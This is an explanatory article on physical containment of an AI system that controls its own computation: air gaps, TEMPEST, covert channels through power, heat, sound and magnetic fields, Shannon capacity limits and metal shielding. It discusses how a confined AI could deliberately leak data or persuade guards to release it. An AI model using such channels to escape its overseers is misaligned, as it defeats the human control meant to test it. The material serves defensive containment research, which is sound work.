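# Physical safeguards against leaks from an AI system that controls its own computation

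## Why isolation is harder when the contained system runs the computer

Physical safeguards against leaks limit the information that can leave a computer by any route other than its intended outputs. They include metal enclosures, filters on power lines, soundproofing, distance and added noise. Governments developed most of them to stop spies from reading the stray emissions of cipher machines and office equipment. AI safety researchers have adopted them to keep an advanced AI system inside the computer it runs on, so that people can study it before deciding whether to trust it with a connection to the outside world.

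The usual starting point is an air gap, the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer and the outside. The glossary of the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), requires that the systems on either side have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them is not automated, so that a person has to carry the data across. Both conditions concern links for moving data, but an air-gapped computer still plugs into the mains and needs cooling.

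An isolated AI system still computes, and computing has physical effects outside the processor. A processor works by moving electric charge in and out of billions of tiny switches. The charge comes from the power supply, so the current in the supply cable rises and falls with the work. Nearly all the energy supplied turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. The changing currents also produce electric and magnetic fields around the wires and make some components vibrate faintly, which is why a laptop can whine under heavy load. Better engineering can reduce these effects but can't eliminate them, because a chip needs current to compute.

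Ordinary, unmodified computer hardware sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete, without a network connection, in an experiment included in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

Two terms need separating here. A side channel is information that escapes through a physical by-product of computing without the program intending it. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a program uses on purpose to send information. The same power cable can serve as either. If an honest encryption program draws slightly more current for some keys than for others, and a spy with a meter notices, the cable is a side channel. If a program picks its workload so that the current spells something out, the cable is a covert channel.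 (Writers are loose about this. MIRI's title speaks of side channels, though the adversary in the study signals deliberately.)

A spy reading a side channel gets only what happens to leak, and the defender can reduce the leak by rewriting the program. A covert channel is harder to stop because the program itself is deliberately sending the information. It can use whichever by-product gets out best and repeat the message indefinitely, so the defender can't fix the problem by rewriting the program.

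### Honest machines and dishonest programs

Emission security began with accidental leaks from trusted equipment. During the Second World War, Bell supplied the US military with a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages. Bell engineers discovered that the machine gave off electrical spikes, from which they could recover the unencrypted text at a distance. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so the engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a working cipher centre, and recorded for an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 per cent of the unencrypted text. Jeffrey Friedman described this in a National Security Agency journal in 1972, and Schneier's *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (2009) pointed readers to his article after the agency declassified it.

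Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its cables and masking its emissions with other signals, all of which remain standard methods. The Signal Corps rejected the modified machine because containing the emissions meant more or less encapsulating it, which trapped heat and made it hard to operate and repair. Commanders were instead warned to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem and read plain text off the line a quarter of a mile away. Officials then extended the zone to a radius of 200 feet, based more on what commanders could be expected to manage than on any technical criterion.

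TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study of leaking emissions and for the standards that limit them. Its central practice is to separate "red" circuits, which carry unencrypted secrets, from "black" circuits, which carry only encrypted or public material. Designers use distance, shielding and filters to keep a secret on a red wire from leaking onto a black one that leaves the building. Testers then check that the equipment's emissions correlate as little as possible with the secret text it is processing.

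Conventional emission security presumes that the secrets sit in known places and that the machine works as intended. Neither assumption holds if the program controlling the computer tries to signal. Any circuit the program can influence might carry a secret, so in effect the whole computer is red, the label for equipment that handles unencrypted secrets. A low correlation between emissions and secrets, measured in a laboratory with ordinary software running, is weak evidence about what another program could emit from the same computer. Shielding still works, because a steel wall weakens a field by the same factor whether the field is accidental or deliberate. But a standard that permits some remaining emission because ordinary equipment leaks little of value through it needs a new justification.

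Research on dishonest programs began in computer science. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer giving private data to a service program written by someone else, and asked how to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. He wanted a solution that would work for an "arbitrary program", and he described six kinds of leak. Some are crude, such as writing to a file that the owner can open. Another uses the bill for the service, because the program can influence the amount and the owner gets a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

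Lampson's last example is the most relevant to physical leaks. A program affects the computer's load, which another program running at the same time can detect. Lampson coined the term "covert channel" for this and observed that suitable coding would get the information through reliably however small the effects were, "provided they are not zero". Weakening the effect slows the leak, possibly to a negligible rate, but doesn't close the channel. His example stays inside one machine, but the idea extends easily to hardware. Shmatikov's lecture slides on Lampson's note, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list both power consumption and system load as covert channels.

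Lampson's remedy was to let the customer, rather than the program, decide what goes into each covert channel. The operating system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious activity. Lampson conceded that the overhead might be high. A customer willing to accept some leakage could reduce the overhead by only bounding the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which information can cross it reliably. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the file and billing leaks with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Defenders using physical safeguards face much the same choice. They can accept the overhead of making the computer's outward behaviour independent of its work, or they can accept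 a leak and try to cap it.

### Boxing an AI

MIRI (2014) cited covert-channel research as a precedent for AI safety because people had usefully studied a security problem decades in advance. But the people who first proposed confining, or "boxing", an AI system were mostly thinking about problems other than covert channels.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which researchers would create advanced AI inside a simulated world and observe it there before giving it any access to ours. He concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI system is useless if nobody can observe it, and observing it lets information out. He worried that a system with enough insight into human psychology could get its observers to release it, so he wanted to restrict what information went in as well as what came out. He thought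 confinement had reasonable prospects with early systems but almost none with a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment. Yampolskiy's essay *The AI containment problem* makes the debt to Lampson explicit and gives a physical example of a covert channel, in which an AI system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send hidden signals. In March 2012, Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* repeated the example and included a remedy, which was to run the AI in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, so that it has no direct access to the real hardware. This remedy is only partial because a virtual machine can block the commands that drive the fan, but the AI still uses the real processor,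 whose work determines how much power the computer draws.

*AI Boxing (Containment)*, an overview of the field by Bloom and Multicore, lists the strategies discussed in Yampolskiy's paper and in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. These include isolating the AI physically and giving it "zero control of any machinery". This rule is sensible enough for robot arms and door locks, but no running program can satisfy it literally, because the computer is also machinery.

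*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, addressed the physical problem more directly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) They noted that an air gap is not enough, since an AI system could signal by adjusting its own computation, and that protection against emissions existed mainly in the military. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) mentioned the conversion of ordinary components into radios among the "extreme strategies" of futurists. They considered software bugs more pressing, having seen critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. They also raised a different objection to air gaps, which was that unplugging the network does not stop the system from tampering with its tests, the monitoring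 software or the hardware it runs on.

None of these authors proposed boxing as a permanent solution. Babcock and colleagues described it as a tool for testing systems that would eventually need safe goals of their own. Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) combined every boxing idea then known into one layered model. It still rated confinement a low-quality solution, but one worth having as an additional measure because it might stop some treacherous systems.

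### Three adversaries

Evidence about physical leaks comes from people defending against quite different opponents, so a reassuring figure from one setting can be misleading in another.

| Adversary | Who controls the program | Can the adversary hide extra hardware? | Work written for this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside spy | The defender, or malware that the spy has planted | Sometimes | TEMPEST standards and the enclosures and filters built to them; constant-time code; demonstrations of leaks across air gaps |
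| State that owns the facility | The state | Yes | MIRI's 2026 study |
| AI system | The AI system | No, unless it recruits people | Babcock and colleagues; the boxing papers; *Guillotine* |

The outside spy is the oldest and best-documented case. TEMPEST and constant-time code both belong here. Constant-time code is written so that its running time does not depend on the secret data it handles. This keeps a program from accidentally revealing secrets through its timing, but does not stop a program from leaking them deliberately. The SL5 standard for AI security also deals mainly with outside attackers. Demonstrations of leaks across air gaps are closer to the AI case, because in them a planted program does the sending. They give some idea of what software alone can achieve with the hardware it finds. They also assume that the spy has set up an outside receiver, meaning any device or person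 beyond the barrier able to pick up what gets through, and has arranged in advance how to decode the program's signal.

MIRI's study concerns a hypothetical arms control agreement between countries that limits what AI chips may do. A state that owns a data centre lets inspectors install monitors on its cables, then tries to smuggle data around them to run forbidden work. The state can bury transmitters in the servers or run optical fibre through the floor, so the defences have to be heavy. But it loses if inspectors catch it once, and the study relies on this weakness throughout. Because the forbidden work needs a great deal of data, the inspectors can also tolerate a leak of several thousand bits per second.

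An AI system is in some ways a weaker opponent, because it has only the components people gave it and may have no accomplice outside. But inspectors who search the cabinets for contraband won't find any, because the sender is software running on approved parts. It is unknown whether fear of getting caught would restrain such a system, and a short message may already be out by the time a monitor raises the alarm. The tolerable leak is also smaller. Several thousand bits per second is far too slow for moving a large AI model, but it is enough to send a page of text every few seconds. The physics in MIRI's study still applies to this case, but its conclusion that defence is affordable, which MIRI offered as an expectation after three weeks' research, does not carry over without a new argument.

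*Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor, the software layer that runs and supervises other programs on a machine, for AI models that might threaten humanity by accident or malice. It assumes that a rogue model may study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it to subvert them later. It therefore calls for designing the processors, memory, network cards and storage together with the software, partly to block leaks through side channels.

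### Four questions for any defence

If the opponent may study its own cage, the natural standard comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is the one permitted secret, since its owner can pick it at random and replace it. Applied to physical safeguards, Kerckhoffs's principle gives one of four questions worth putting to each of them:

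- Does the limit hold for every program the system could run? A monitor that looks for known signalling patterns fails here; a wall may pass. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a paper that derives the impossibility of total containment from the theory of computing, makes this question more pressing. Its argument turns on the impossibility of working out in advance what an arbitrary program will do. A limit that is the same for all programs requires no such forecast.
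- Does the limit hold if the system knows the design completely? Babcock and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system from learning what tripwires surround it. MIRI suggests telling the adversary that the sensors exceed a certain sensitivity and refusing to say by how much. Both may help, and both lose some of their force if the details get out. Random noise is different, because knowing how a generator works does not reveal its next output.
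- Can the system alter the safeguard? A filter bolted to a wall and a software setting that caps the processor's power may give the same protection on paper. The setting is only as good as the barrier between the program and the setting.
- Does the limit depend on who is listening outside? The wartime control zone did. It assumed that nobody with a good receiver would get within a certain distance.

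A physics-based safeguard sets a limit that holds for every program, even if the system knows the safeguard completely. An ignorance-based safeguard works only while the system knows of no way to signal. The questions about alteration and listeners apply to both kinds, and a sound physical barrier can still fail on either.

Suppose a computer is in a closed steel room with a lamp that its program can switch on and off, and the defender wants no light signal to get out. Light entering steel fades within tens of nanometres. If each drop to 37 per cent of its power takes a generous 50 nanometres, a wall one millimetre thick causes 20,000 such drops. Engineers measure attenuation, the reduction in a signal's strength across a barrier, in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Each drop is about 4.3 dB, so the wall provides some 87,000 dB of attenuation.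 Ten watts of visible light is about 3 × 10¹⁹ photons per second, and 200 dB would already cut that to one photon every few seconds.

The limit is calculated from the lamp's power and the wall's thickness, not the pattern of flashes, so it holds for every program, even if the system has read the blueprints. A larger telescope outside doesn't help, because there is no light for it to collect. The system might still alter the enclosure, and that risk depends on the door. If the computer operates the lock, the wall's 87,000 dB of attenuation gives little protection. People can also defeat the shielding by leaving the door open, as staff sometimes did when American officials installed shielded rooms for secret work.

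If the defender removes the steel and only hides the lamp from the system, by taking it out of the manuals and deleting the software that controls it, no light gets out as long as the system doesn't discover the lamp. On an ordinary day, this arrangement looks the same from outside as the one with the steel.

Even the steel room blocks only the lamp's light. The lamp still warms the wall and draws current through a cable from outside, so at least two other channels remain. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. MIRI's study is more optimistic. It argues that the physical channels are finite in number and that a defender can cover them all, though it calls this a strong claim and invites readers to attack its list.

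## What physical law limits, and how much leakage is too much

A millimetre of steel blocks visible light so completely that nobody needs to calculate what gets through. Most barriers are weaker and let through a faint signal, which mixes with the noise outside. The defender needs to know how much information a receiver could recover from that mixture. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, derived an upper limit on that amount which holds for every possible code, including ones not yet invented.

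### Decibels and channel capacity

Engineers use decibels because the reductions from successive barriers multiply, and decibels turn that multiplication into addition. If a wall lets through a ten-thousandth of a signal's power and the distance beyond it leaves a thousandth of that, a ten-millionth remains. In decibels, this is 40 + 30 = 70. A value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio, so 3 dB is roughly a factor of two and 60 dB is a factor of a million. A signal-to-noise ratio is the signal's power divided by the noise's power at the receiver. It is negative in decibels when the signal is weaker than the noise, so at −20 dB the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power.

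The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the capacity of a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width of the available frequency range in hertz, which determines how many independent pulses per second the channel can carry. S and N are the powers of the signal and the noise within that range, and the formula uses their plain ratio instead of decibels. The stronger the signal is relative to the noise, the more levels of strength a receiver can tell apart in each pulse, and the logarithm converts the number of levels into bits. A good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below C, but no code can do so above C.

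MIRI applies the formula to a power cable with 10,000 hertz of usable bandwidth. If signal and noise are equally strong, the logarithm equals 1 and the capacity is 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the capacity is about 66,600 bits per second, so a hundredfold increase in signal power yields less than seven times the rate. The capacities of separate channels add, so 64 such cables serving a group of eight server racks have a total capacity of between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second.

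Because capacity depends on the logarithm of 1 + S/N, weakening a strong signal reduces capacity by a much smaller proportion. Cutting the signal from 40 dB above the noise to 30 dB above removes only a quarter of the capacity. Once the signal is well below the noise, log₂(1 + S/N) is about 1.44 × S/N, so every further 10 dB reduction cuts capacity tenfold. Capacity never reaches zero while any signal remains, which is Lampson's point about small effects in mathematical form.

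MIRI gives two targets for weak signals, and both are correct. To hold capacity to 1 per cent of bandwidth, S/N must be no more than 2^0.01 − 1, or about 0.007, which is −21.6 dB. MIRI rounds this to −22 dB, which is slightly stricter. To hold a band one gigahertz wide (a billion hertz) to 1,000 bits per second, capacity must be no more than a millionth of bandwidth, which requires an S/N of at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷, or −61.6 dB. At MIRI's rounded figure of −62 dB, the capacity is about 910 bits per second.

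These targets are signal-to-noise ratios at the receiver and are easy to confuse with a wall's attenuation. MIRI notes for comparison that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 dB. Such an enclosure meets the −62 dB target only if the signal inside is no more than 38 dB, or about 6,300 times, stronger than the noise outside.

The noise outside the enclosure may be as weak as the thermal noise that warm objects emit, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz at room temperature. Against that noise alone, a receiver needs at least 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules of signal energy for each bit, however wide the band. Suppose a computer emits a microwatt of stray radio power inside a 100 dB enclosure, and a perfect receiver catches everything that gets out. The upper limit is then about 36,000 bits per second, and reducing it to one bit per second would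 take another 46 dB. A real antenna would catch much less, but a defender who wants a guarantee can't rely on the listener having poor equipment. MIRI's design makes up the difference partly by adding noise.

The formula can underestimate leakage if the noise is uneven across frequencies or predictable. MIRI uses the simple version because, with a weak signal, capacity depends only on the signal's total power and the noise per hertz, so spreading the signal over more frequencies gains nothing. This is true if the noise is equally strong at every frequency. If it isn't, the sender can use the quietest part of the band, so a safe calculation has to be based on the noise level there. Predictable noise, such as a regular hum, protects less than its power suggests because a receiver can learn the pattern and subtract it.

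### What gets out at a given rate

The residual rate is the upper limit on what can still leak once a defence is in place. Whether a given rate is tolerable depends on what the defender is trying to keep inside.

MIRI's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. At one byte each, the parameters total 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. The table below shows the same calculation for smaller secrets, assuming 3,000 characters per page and no compression.

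| Residual rate (bits per second) | 64-bit encryption key | One page of text | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.01 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.5 years |
| 100 | 0.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 180 years |
| 1 | 1 minute | 7 hours | 18,000 years |
| 0.1 | 11 minutes | 3 days | 180,000 years |
| 0.002 | 9 hours | 5 months | 9 million years |

At one bit per second, leaking the model's parameters would take longer than recorded history, but about 10 kilobytes, or between three and four pages of text, could still leak every day. That is more than enough for a password or instructions to an accomplice, so a limit chosen to protect the parameters may do almost nothing to stop a short message.

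Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, reach a similar conclusion about data centres under an international agreement. They design a device to record and clean all the traffic on a data centre's outside links, but consider it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit. They worry that an operator could run a hidden computation inside and send out only the result through a very slow channel. They think nearly all useful results are too large for this. Some are clearly small enough, though. Finding the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number takes an enormous computation, but one factor is only 1,024 bits long and would take 17 minutes to send at one bit per second. Cankaya and colleagues leave the study of harm from very low outbound rates to future work, and suggest also monitoring the computation itself.

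They also estimate that a large cluster's answers to its customers could conceal up to 40 million bits per second, in the worst case and before further countermeasures. If a confined system's answers go out to the public, limiting leakage through its power cable to one bit per second achieves very little. Such strict limits make sense for a system whose answers stay inside the facility or are short and closely checked.

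### Official thresholds and the small message criterion

The US Department of Defense set numerical limits for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book. The limits applied to leaks between programs on a shared computer, but a bit per second is the same rate whatever carries the information. The Orange Book classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak that fast. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Administrators were supposed to be able to audit channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

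A companion guide to covert channels followed in 1993 as part of *The Rainbow Books*, a colour-coded series of government manuals. It recommended eliminating channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, slowing any that remained to one bit per second or less, and ignoring those below 0.1. According to the guide, no specific policy justified these numbers, but one bit per second was acceptable in most environments, and going lower could slow the computer for everyone.

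They then gave two examples in which the numbers would be badly wrong. In one, a computer processes 10,000 satellite images and leaks 10,000 bits per second. An image takes about 200 seconds to escape, so an hour of leaking releases less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and they considered the threat negligible. In the other, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A leak of only 0.1 bits per second gives away a key in under 11 minutes, so they suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the leak rate in the first example.

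Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to relying on capacity at all. Capacity is a long-run average, and they constructed channels that have zero capacity but still leak messages. In one, the first bit takes one clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) approaches zero as n grows, and the capacity is exactly zero. Yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, so its capacity is also zero.

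Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It covers the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to get out, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. A defender would specify, for instance, that no 10-bit message may leave within a week at better than a certain accuracy. They didn't propose universal values, since the right ones depend on how sensitive the secret is. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later distinguished systems that fail if a small, fixed amount of information escapes from those that fail only if information keeps escaping fast enough. A confined AI that holds its own parameters and might also want to send a message belongs in both groups.

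The zero-capacity examples work because the channels change over time, but physical barriers are often steadier. If the wall, the noise and the computer's maximum emitted power all stay the same, the total leakage over any period is at most the capacity multiplied by the time. A 30-day experiment behind a barrier with a residual rate of 0.001 bits per second can therefore leak at most 2,592 bits, or about 320 characters. This suggests setting a limit on the total leakage for the whole experiment instead of on the rate. The calculation no longer holds if someone leaves a shielded door open for a minute, because the channel then changes over time, as it does in the example with a burst in the first tick.

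Fidelity matters most for the shortest message, a single yes or no. If the whole experiment can leak at most a hundredth of a bit, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the best possible receiver guesses correctly about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So a defender can make even a one-bit message nearly worthless, but only by keeping the residual leak rate far below any in the Orange Book.

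### Can the limits bind a superintelligence?

Shannon's formula applies however clever the sender is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) extend this idea into a general hypothesis in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which describes their work for RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that an AI system far more capable than any person would still face limits from physics, information theory and computation, and that engineers could build reliable safeguards on those limits. They expect these safeguards to make an attack take more resources and time, and to make it more likely that someone notices, but not to provide perfect containment.

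They illustrate this with a contest in which two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan starts by finding stored encryption keys and eventually invents new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment, adopting encryption meant to withstand quantum computers and finally using a one-time pad. This is a random key as long as the message, which they use once and discard. To anyone without the key, every message of that length is equally plausible, so extra computing power doesn't help AIvan.

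AIvan eavesdrops, but a confined AI is trying to send information, and encryption can't stop a sender, who could even use it to hide what a message says. Most of the argument for physical containment therefore doesn't depend on limits on computation, which helps because those limits are the most disputed part. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that computational complexity theory gives no practical bound on what an AI can do. The theory's results mainly concern methods guaranteed to solve every case of a problem, and an attacker may need to solve only one. Shannon's limit does not have this weakness, provided the defender has correct values for the power, noise and bandwidth.

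Critics of the RAND hypothesis reply that people of ordinary intelligence have already beaten these safeguards. They point out that the Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, that an attacker can get past metal shielding and encryption by manipulating people, and that capping bandwidth helps little if the attacker needs hardly any. Only some of these objections count against the physics.

Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a human failure. It spread on removable drives that people plugged in, and an air gap by definition doesn't stop a person from carrying data across. Persuading someone to hand over a key or open a shielded door is also a human failure. The critics could have made a stronger case by citing physical failures. The transmission through concrete at 100,000 bits per second crossed an air gap without human help, and MIRI cites another demonstration that reached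 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a metal enclosure. In both cases, the barrier wasn't built to stop the kind of signal used. The objection about bandwidth is correct, but it concerns where defenders set the limit.

Human failures are harder to bound than physical ones, which defenders can fix by specifying a better barrier and measuring it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work and risks detection, and they recommend requiring several people to agree before anything happens. If three guards each have a one-in-ten chance of giving in, and their decisions are independent, all three give in once in a thousand attempts. But their decisions may not be independent, because an argument that persuades one guard may well persuade colleagues with the same training. In that case, the true figure could be close to one in ten.

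### Whether the list of channels is complete

A limit on each channel is useful only if the defender knows about all of them. MIRI's list of the physical channels has seven entries:

- electromagnetic waves, including radio, light and signals in hidden optical fibre
- sound in air
- sound in solids
- sound in cooling water
- electrical signals in power lines
- electrical signals in cooling water
- people carrying things in or out

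There is a good argument that a list of this kind can be complete. Information needs a physical carrier, and known physics offers few that a computer can influence. Electromagnetic fields and moving matter, which includes sound and heat, account for everything on MIRI's list. Of the other known forces, gravity is far too weak at this scale and the two nuclear forces don't reach beyond the atomic nucleus. A defender also doesn't need to foresee every process inside the computer, because any leak has to cross the boundary of the room. Lampson's doubts about finding every channel concerned programs sharing one machine, where no such boundary exists.

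MIRI's list is less complete than its claim suggests, because it sets aside several channels as too slow to matter, including heat and low-frequency magnetic fields. Low frequency limits a channel's rate, but the rate also depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. A channel only 10 hertz wide with a signal 60 dB above the noise has a capacity of about 200 bits per second. That is negligible to an inspector looking for smuggled model parameters, but it is twice the rate the Orange Book considered high. Heat and magnetism therefore belong on the list for anyone confining an AI. Radioactivity, which MIRI also sets aside, can stay off the list because ordinary software cannot change how fast atoms decay.

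The list also omits leaks through paperwork. Lampson's example of the bill applies to any facility that buys electricity, because the program influences how much the computer uses and the supplier learns the amount. Billing once a month in rounded amounts would reduce this leak to a few bits.

Unknown physics is harder to dismiss, because AIvan could try to discover some as a last resort, and no calculation can exclude a carrier that nobody has heard of. But physicists have studied ordinary matter at ordinary energies very closely, and an undiscovered effect strong enough to carry a signal out of a computer would probably have disturbed some sensitive experiment by now. Someone outside would also need a receiver for the signal.

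An overlooked use of known physics is much more likely, as when an automated search for an oscillator circuit produced a radio receiver instead. MIRI recounts other leaks that would have surprised most computer users. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed publicly that a listener outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen, which intelligence agencies already knew. Researchers recovered encryption keys from the sound of a computer in 2013, and speech from the light of a hanging bulb in 2020. These leaks travelled by radio, sound and light, which are all on the list. They support blocking and measuring each carrier across its whole range instead of guarding only against known tricks. MIRI hasn't yet tested its design in this way, and expects the parties to any agreement to want a prototype, and to have people try to defeat it, before they rely on the design.

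## Metal shielding against electric, magnetic and radio emissions

MIRI's list of physical channels starts with electromagnetic waves, and the usual defence against them is a closed metal box or room, often called a Faraday cage. A thin steel sheet blocks light, but a slowly changing magnetic field can pass through a centimetre of copper. An attenuation figure for a shield therefore means little unless it specifies the frequency range and type of field.

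### How metal stops a field

Metal contains electrons that are free to move. The electric field of an arriving wave pushes them back and forth, and the moving electrons produce a field of their own. This field largely cancels the incoming wave beyond the surface and travels back in front of it as a reflection. The part of the wave that enters the metal drives currents through it, and the metal's resistance turns their energy into heat, a process called absorption.

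A wall's shielding effectiveness is how much it weakens a signal compared with having no wall. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook from the US Navy's facilities engineering command (NAVFAC), calculates it by adding the reflection and absorption losses in decibels. A third term corrects for waves that reflect back and forth inside the metal, but engineers usually ignore it once absorption exceeds about 10 dB.

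Absorption weakens the field by the same fraction in each equal thickness of metal. The skin depth, δ, is the thickness over which the field's strength falls to about 37 per cent. For a good conductor it is

δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ)

where f is the frequency, σ is the metal's electrical conductivity and μ is its permeability, a measure of how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. Power varies with the square of field strength, so each skin depth leaves about 13.5 per cent of the power, a loss of 8.7 dB. (The steps in the example of the lamp were half that size because there the power itself fell to 37 per cent.)

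In Compliance Magazine's *Military Shielding* lists copper's conductivity as 5.8 × 10⁷ siemens per metre. For a copper sheet one millimetre thick, the formula gives these results:

| Frequency | Skin depth | Skin depths in 1 mm | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz (radio) | 0.0021 mm | 480 | 4,160 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.66 mm | 1.5 | 13 dB |
| 50 Hz (mains power) | 9.3 mm | 0.11 | 0.9 dB |

The absorption formula in *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a US military handbook, gives the same figures. At 1 GHz the sheet is, for practical purposes, a perfect barrier, but at 50 Hz it absorbs less than a fifth of the power. Steel works as well as copper at radio frequencies. MIRI calculates that a millimetre of mild steel is about 140 skin depths thick at 800 MHz, which gives about 1,200 dB of absorption.

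### Slow magnetic fields

A shield that absorbs little can still work well if it reflects well. Metal reflects low-frequency electric fields almost completely, but it reflects low-frequency magnetic fields less well. The difference is due to impedance, the ratio of a wave's electric field to its magnetic field. Metal has a very low impedance, and the greater the mismatch between the wave's impedance and its own, the more it reflects. Far from a source, every wave in air has the same impedance, which is much higher than the metal's. Close to a loop of current, the field is mostly magnetic and its impedance is low, so more of it enters the metal.

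"Close" means within about a sixth of a wavelength. That is five centimetres at 1 GHz but nearly five kilometres at 10 kHz, so at low frequencies anyone listening from the street counts as close. A computer's supply cables carry large currents that vary with its work, and these currents produce low-frequency magnetic fields.

Complete rooms do better than the absorption figures suggest, since currents can circulate around the whole enclosure and oppose the field. Measurements still show weaker shielding at low frequencies. In the 1960s, Lasitter's *Construction and Evaluation of a Prototype Electromagnetically Shielded Room* reported tests of a sheet-metal room with continuously soldered seams that the US Navy had built as a model for larger ones. The room's lowest shielding effectiveness was 65 dB, at 14 kHz. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure*, which describes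 a common modern room, specifies 100 dB against magnetic fields at 100 kHz, but 56 dB at 14 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz.

The low frequency of these fields also limits how much data they can carry. If an unshielded signal were as strong as the noise at the receiver across the lowest 1,000 hertz, the capacity would be 1,000 bits per second. Reducing the signal by 20 dB throughout that band would cut the capacity to about 14 bits per second. A real room shields less well below 1 kHz than at 1 kHz, so the true capacity would lie between these two figures. Even the lower rate is well above the one bit per second that the Orange Book found acceptable.

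Published demonstrations are in the same range. MIRI cites one that reached 5 bits per second through a shielding bag over 12.5 centimetres, and another that used purpose-built hardware to reach 100 bits per second through a millimetre of aluminium. It also cites measurements through a centimetre of copper, in which the field that got through was steady below 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz.

The usual remedy is a metal with high permeability. Absorption rises with the square root of the product of permeability and conductivity, so a poor conductor can make a good magnetic shield. Mu-metal, a nickel-iron alloy, has about 3 per cent of copper's conductivity but up to 80,000 times its permeability. A millimetre of it absorbs about 45 dB at 50 Hz, compared with 0.9 dB for copper. A millimetre of ordinary steel absorbs about 12 dB at the same frequency using the values in In Compliance Magazine,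 or about 5 dB using the lower permeability of 200 that NAVFAC treats as a minimum for sheet steel at low frequencies.

These alloys have drawbacks. A strong enough field saturates the metal, which then responds much less to further increases. Permeability also falls at higher frequencies, and bending or hammering mu-metal reduces it, so builders have to form the sheets carefully and often heat-treat them afterwards. No thickness of metal works at every frequency. The sheet that absorbs 45 dB at 50 Hz absorbs about 6 dB at 1 Hz. But the band below 1 Hz can carry very little data, so blocking still lower frequencies gains less and less. A defender who needs a very small residual leak rate can add metal until the remaining band is narrow, then rely on distance or noise to limit what still gets through.

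### Doors, seams, vents and pipes

Half a millimetre of steel is ample to block radio waves, so in practice they escape through gaps. According to NAVFAC, calculations show that a room with 100 dB of shielding would be easy to build from many metals if it could be seamless and have no openings. NAVFAC lists the door first among the features that limit real rooms, followed by bolted seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and openings for air and drainage.

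A gap in the shield leaks because it interrupts the currents that would otherwise cancel the field. It radiates best when its length approaches half a wavelength, which is 15 centimetres at 1 GHz and 1.5 centimetres at 10 GHz. The bolts in a typical modular room are 7.5 to 10 centimetres apart, so a poorly tightened seam can radiate efficiently in this range. A hairline crack in a weld may also leak. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a template for construction contracts, warns that welds that look highly satisfactory may fail the electromagnetic test.

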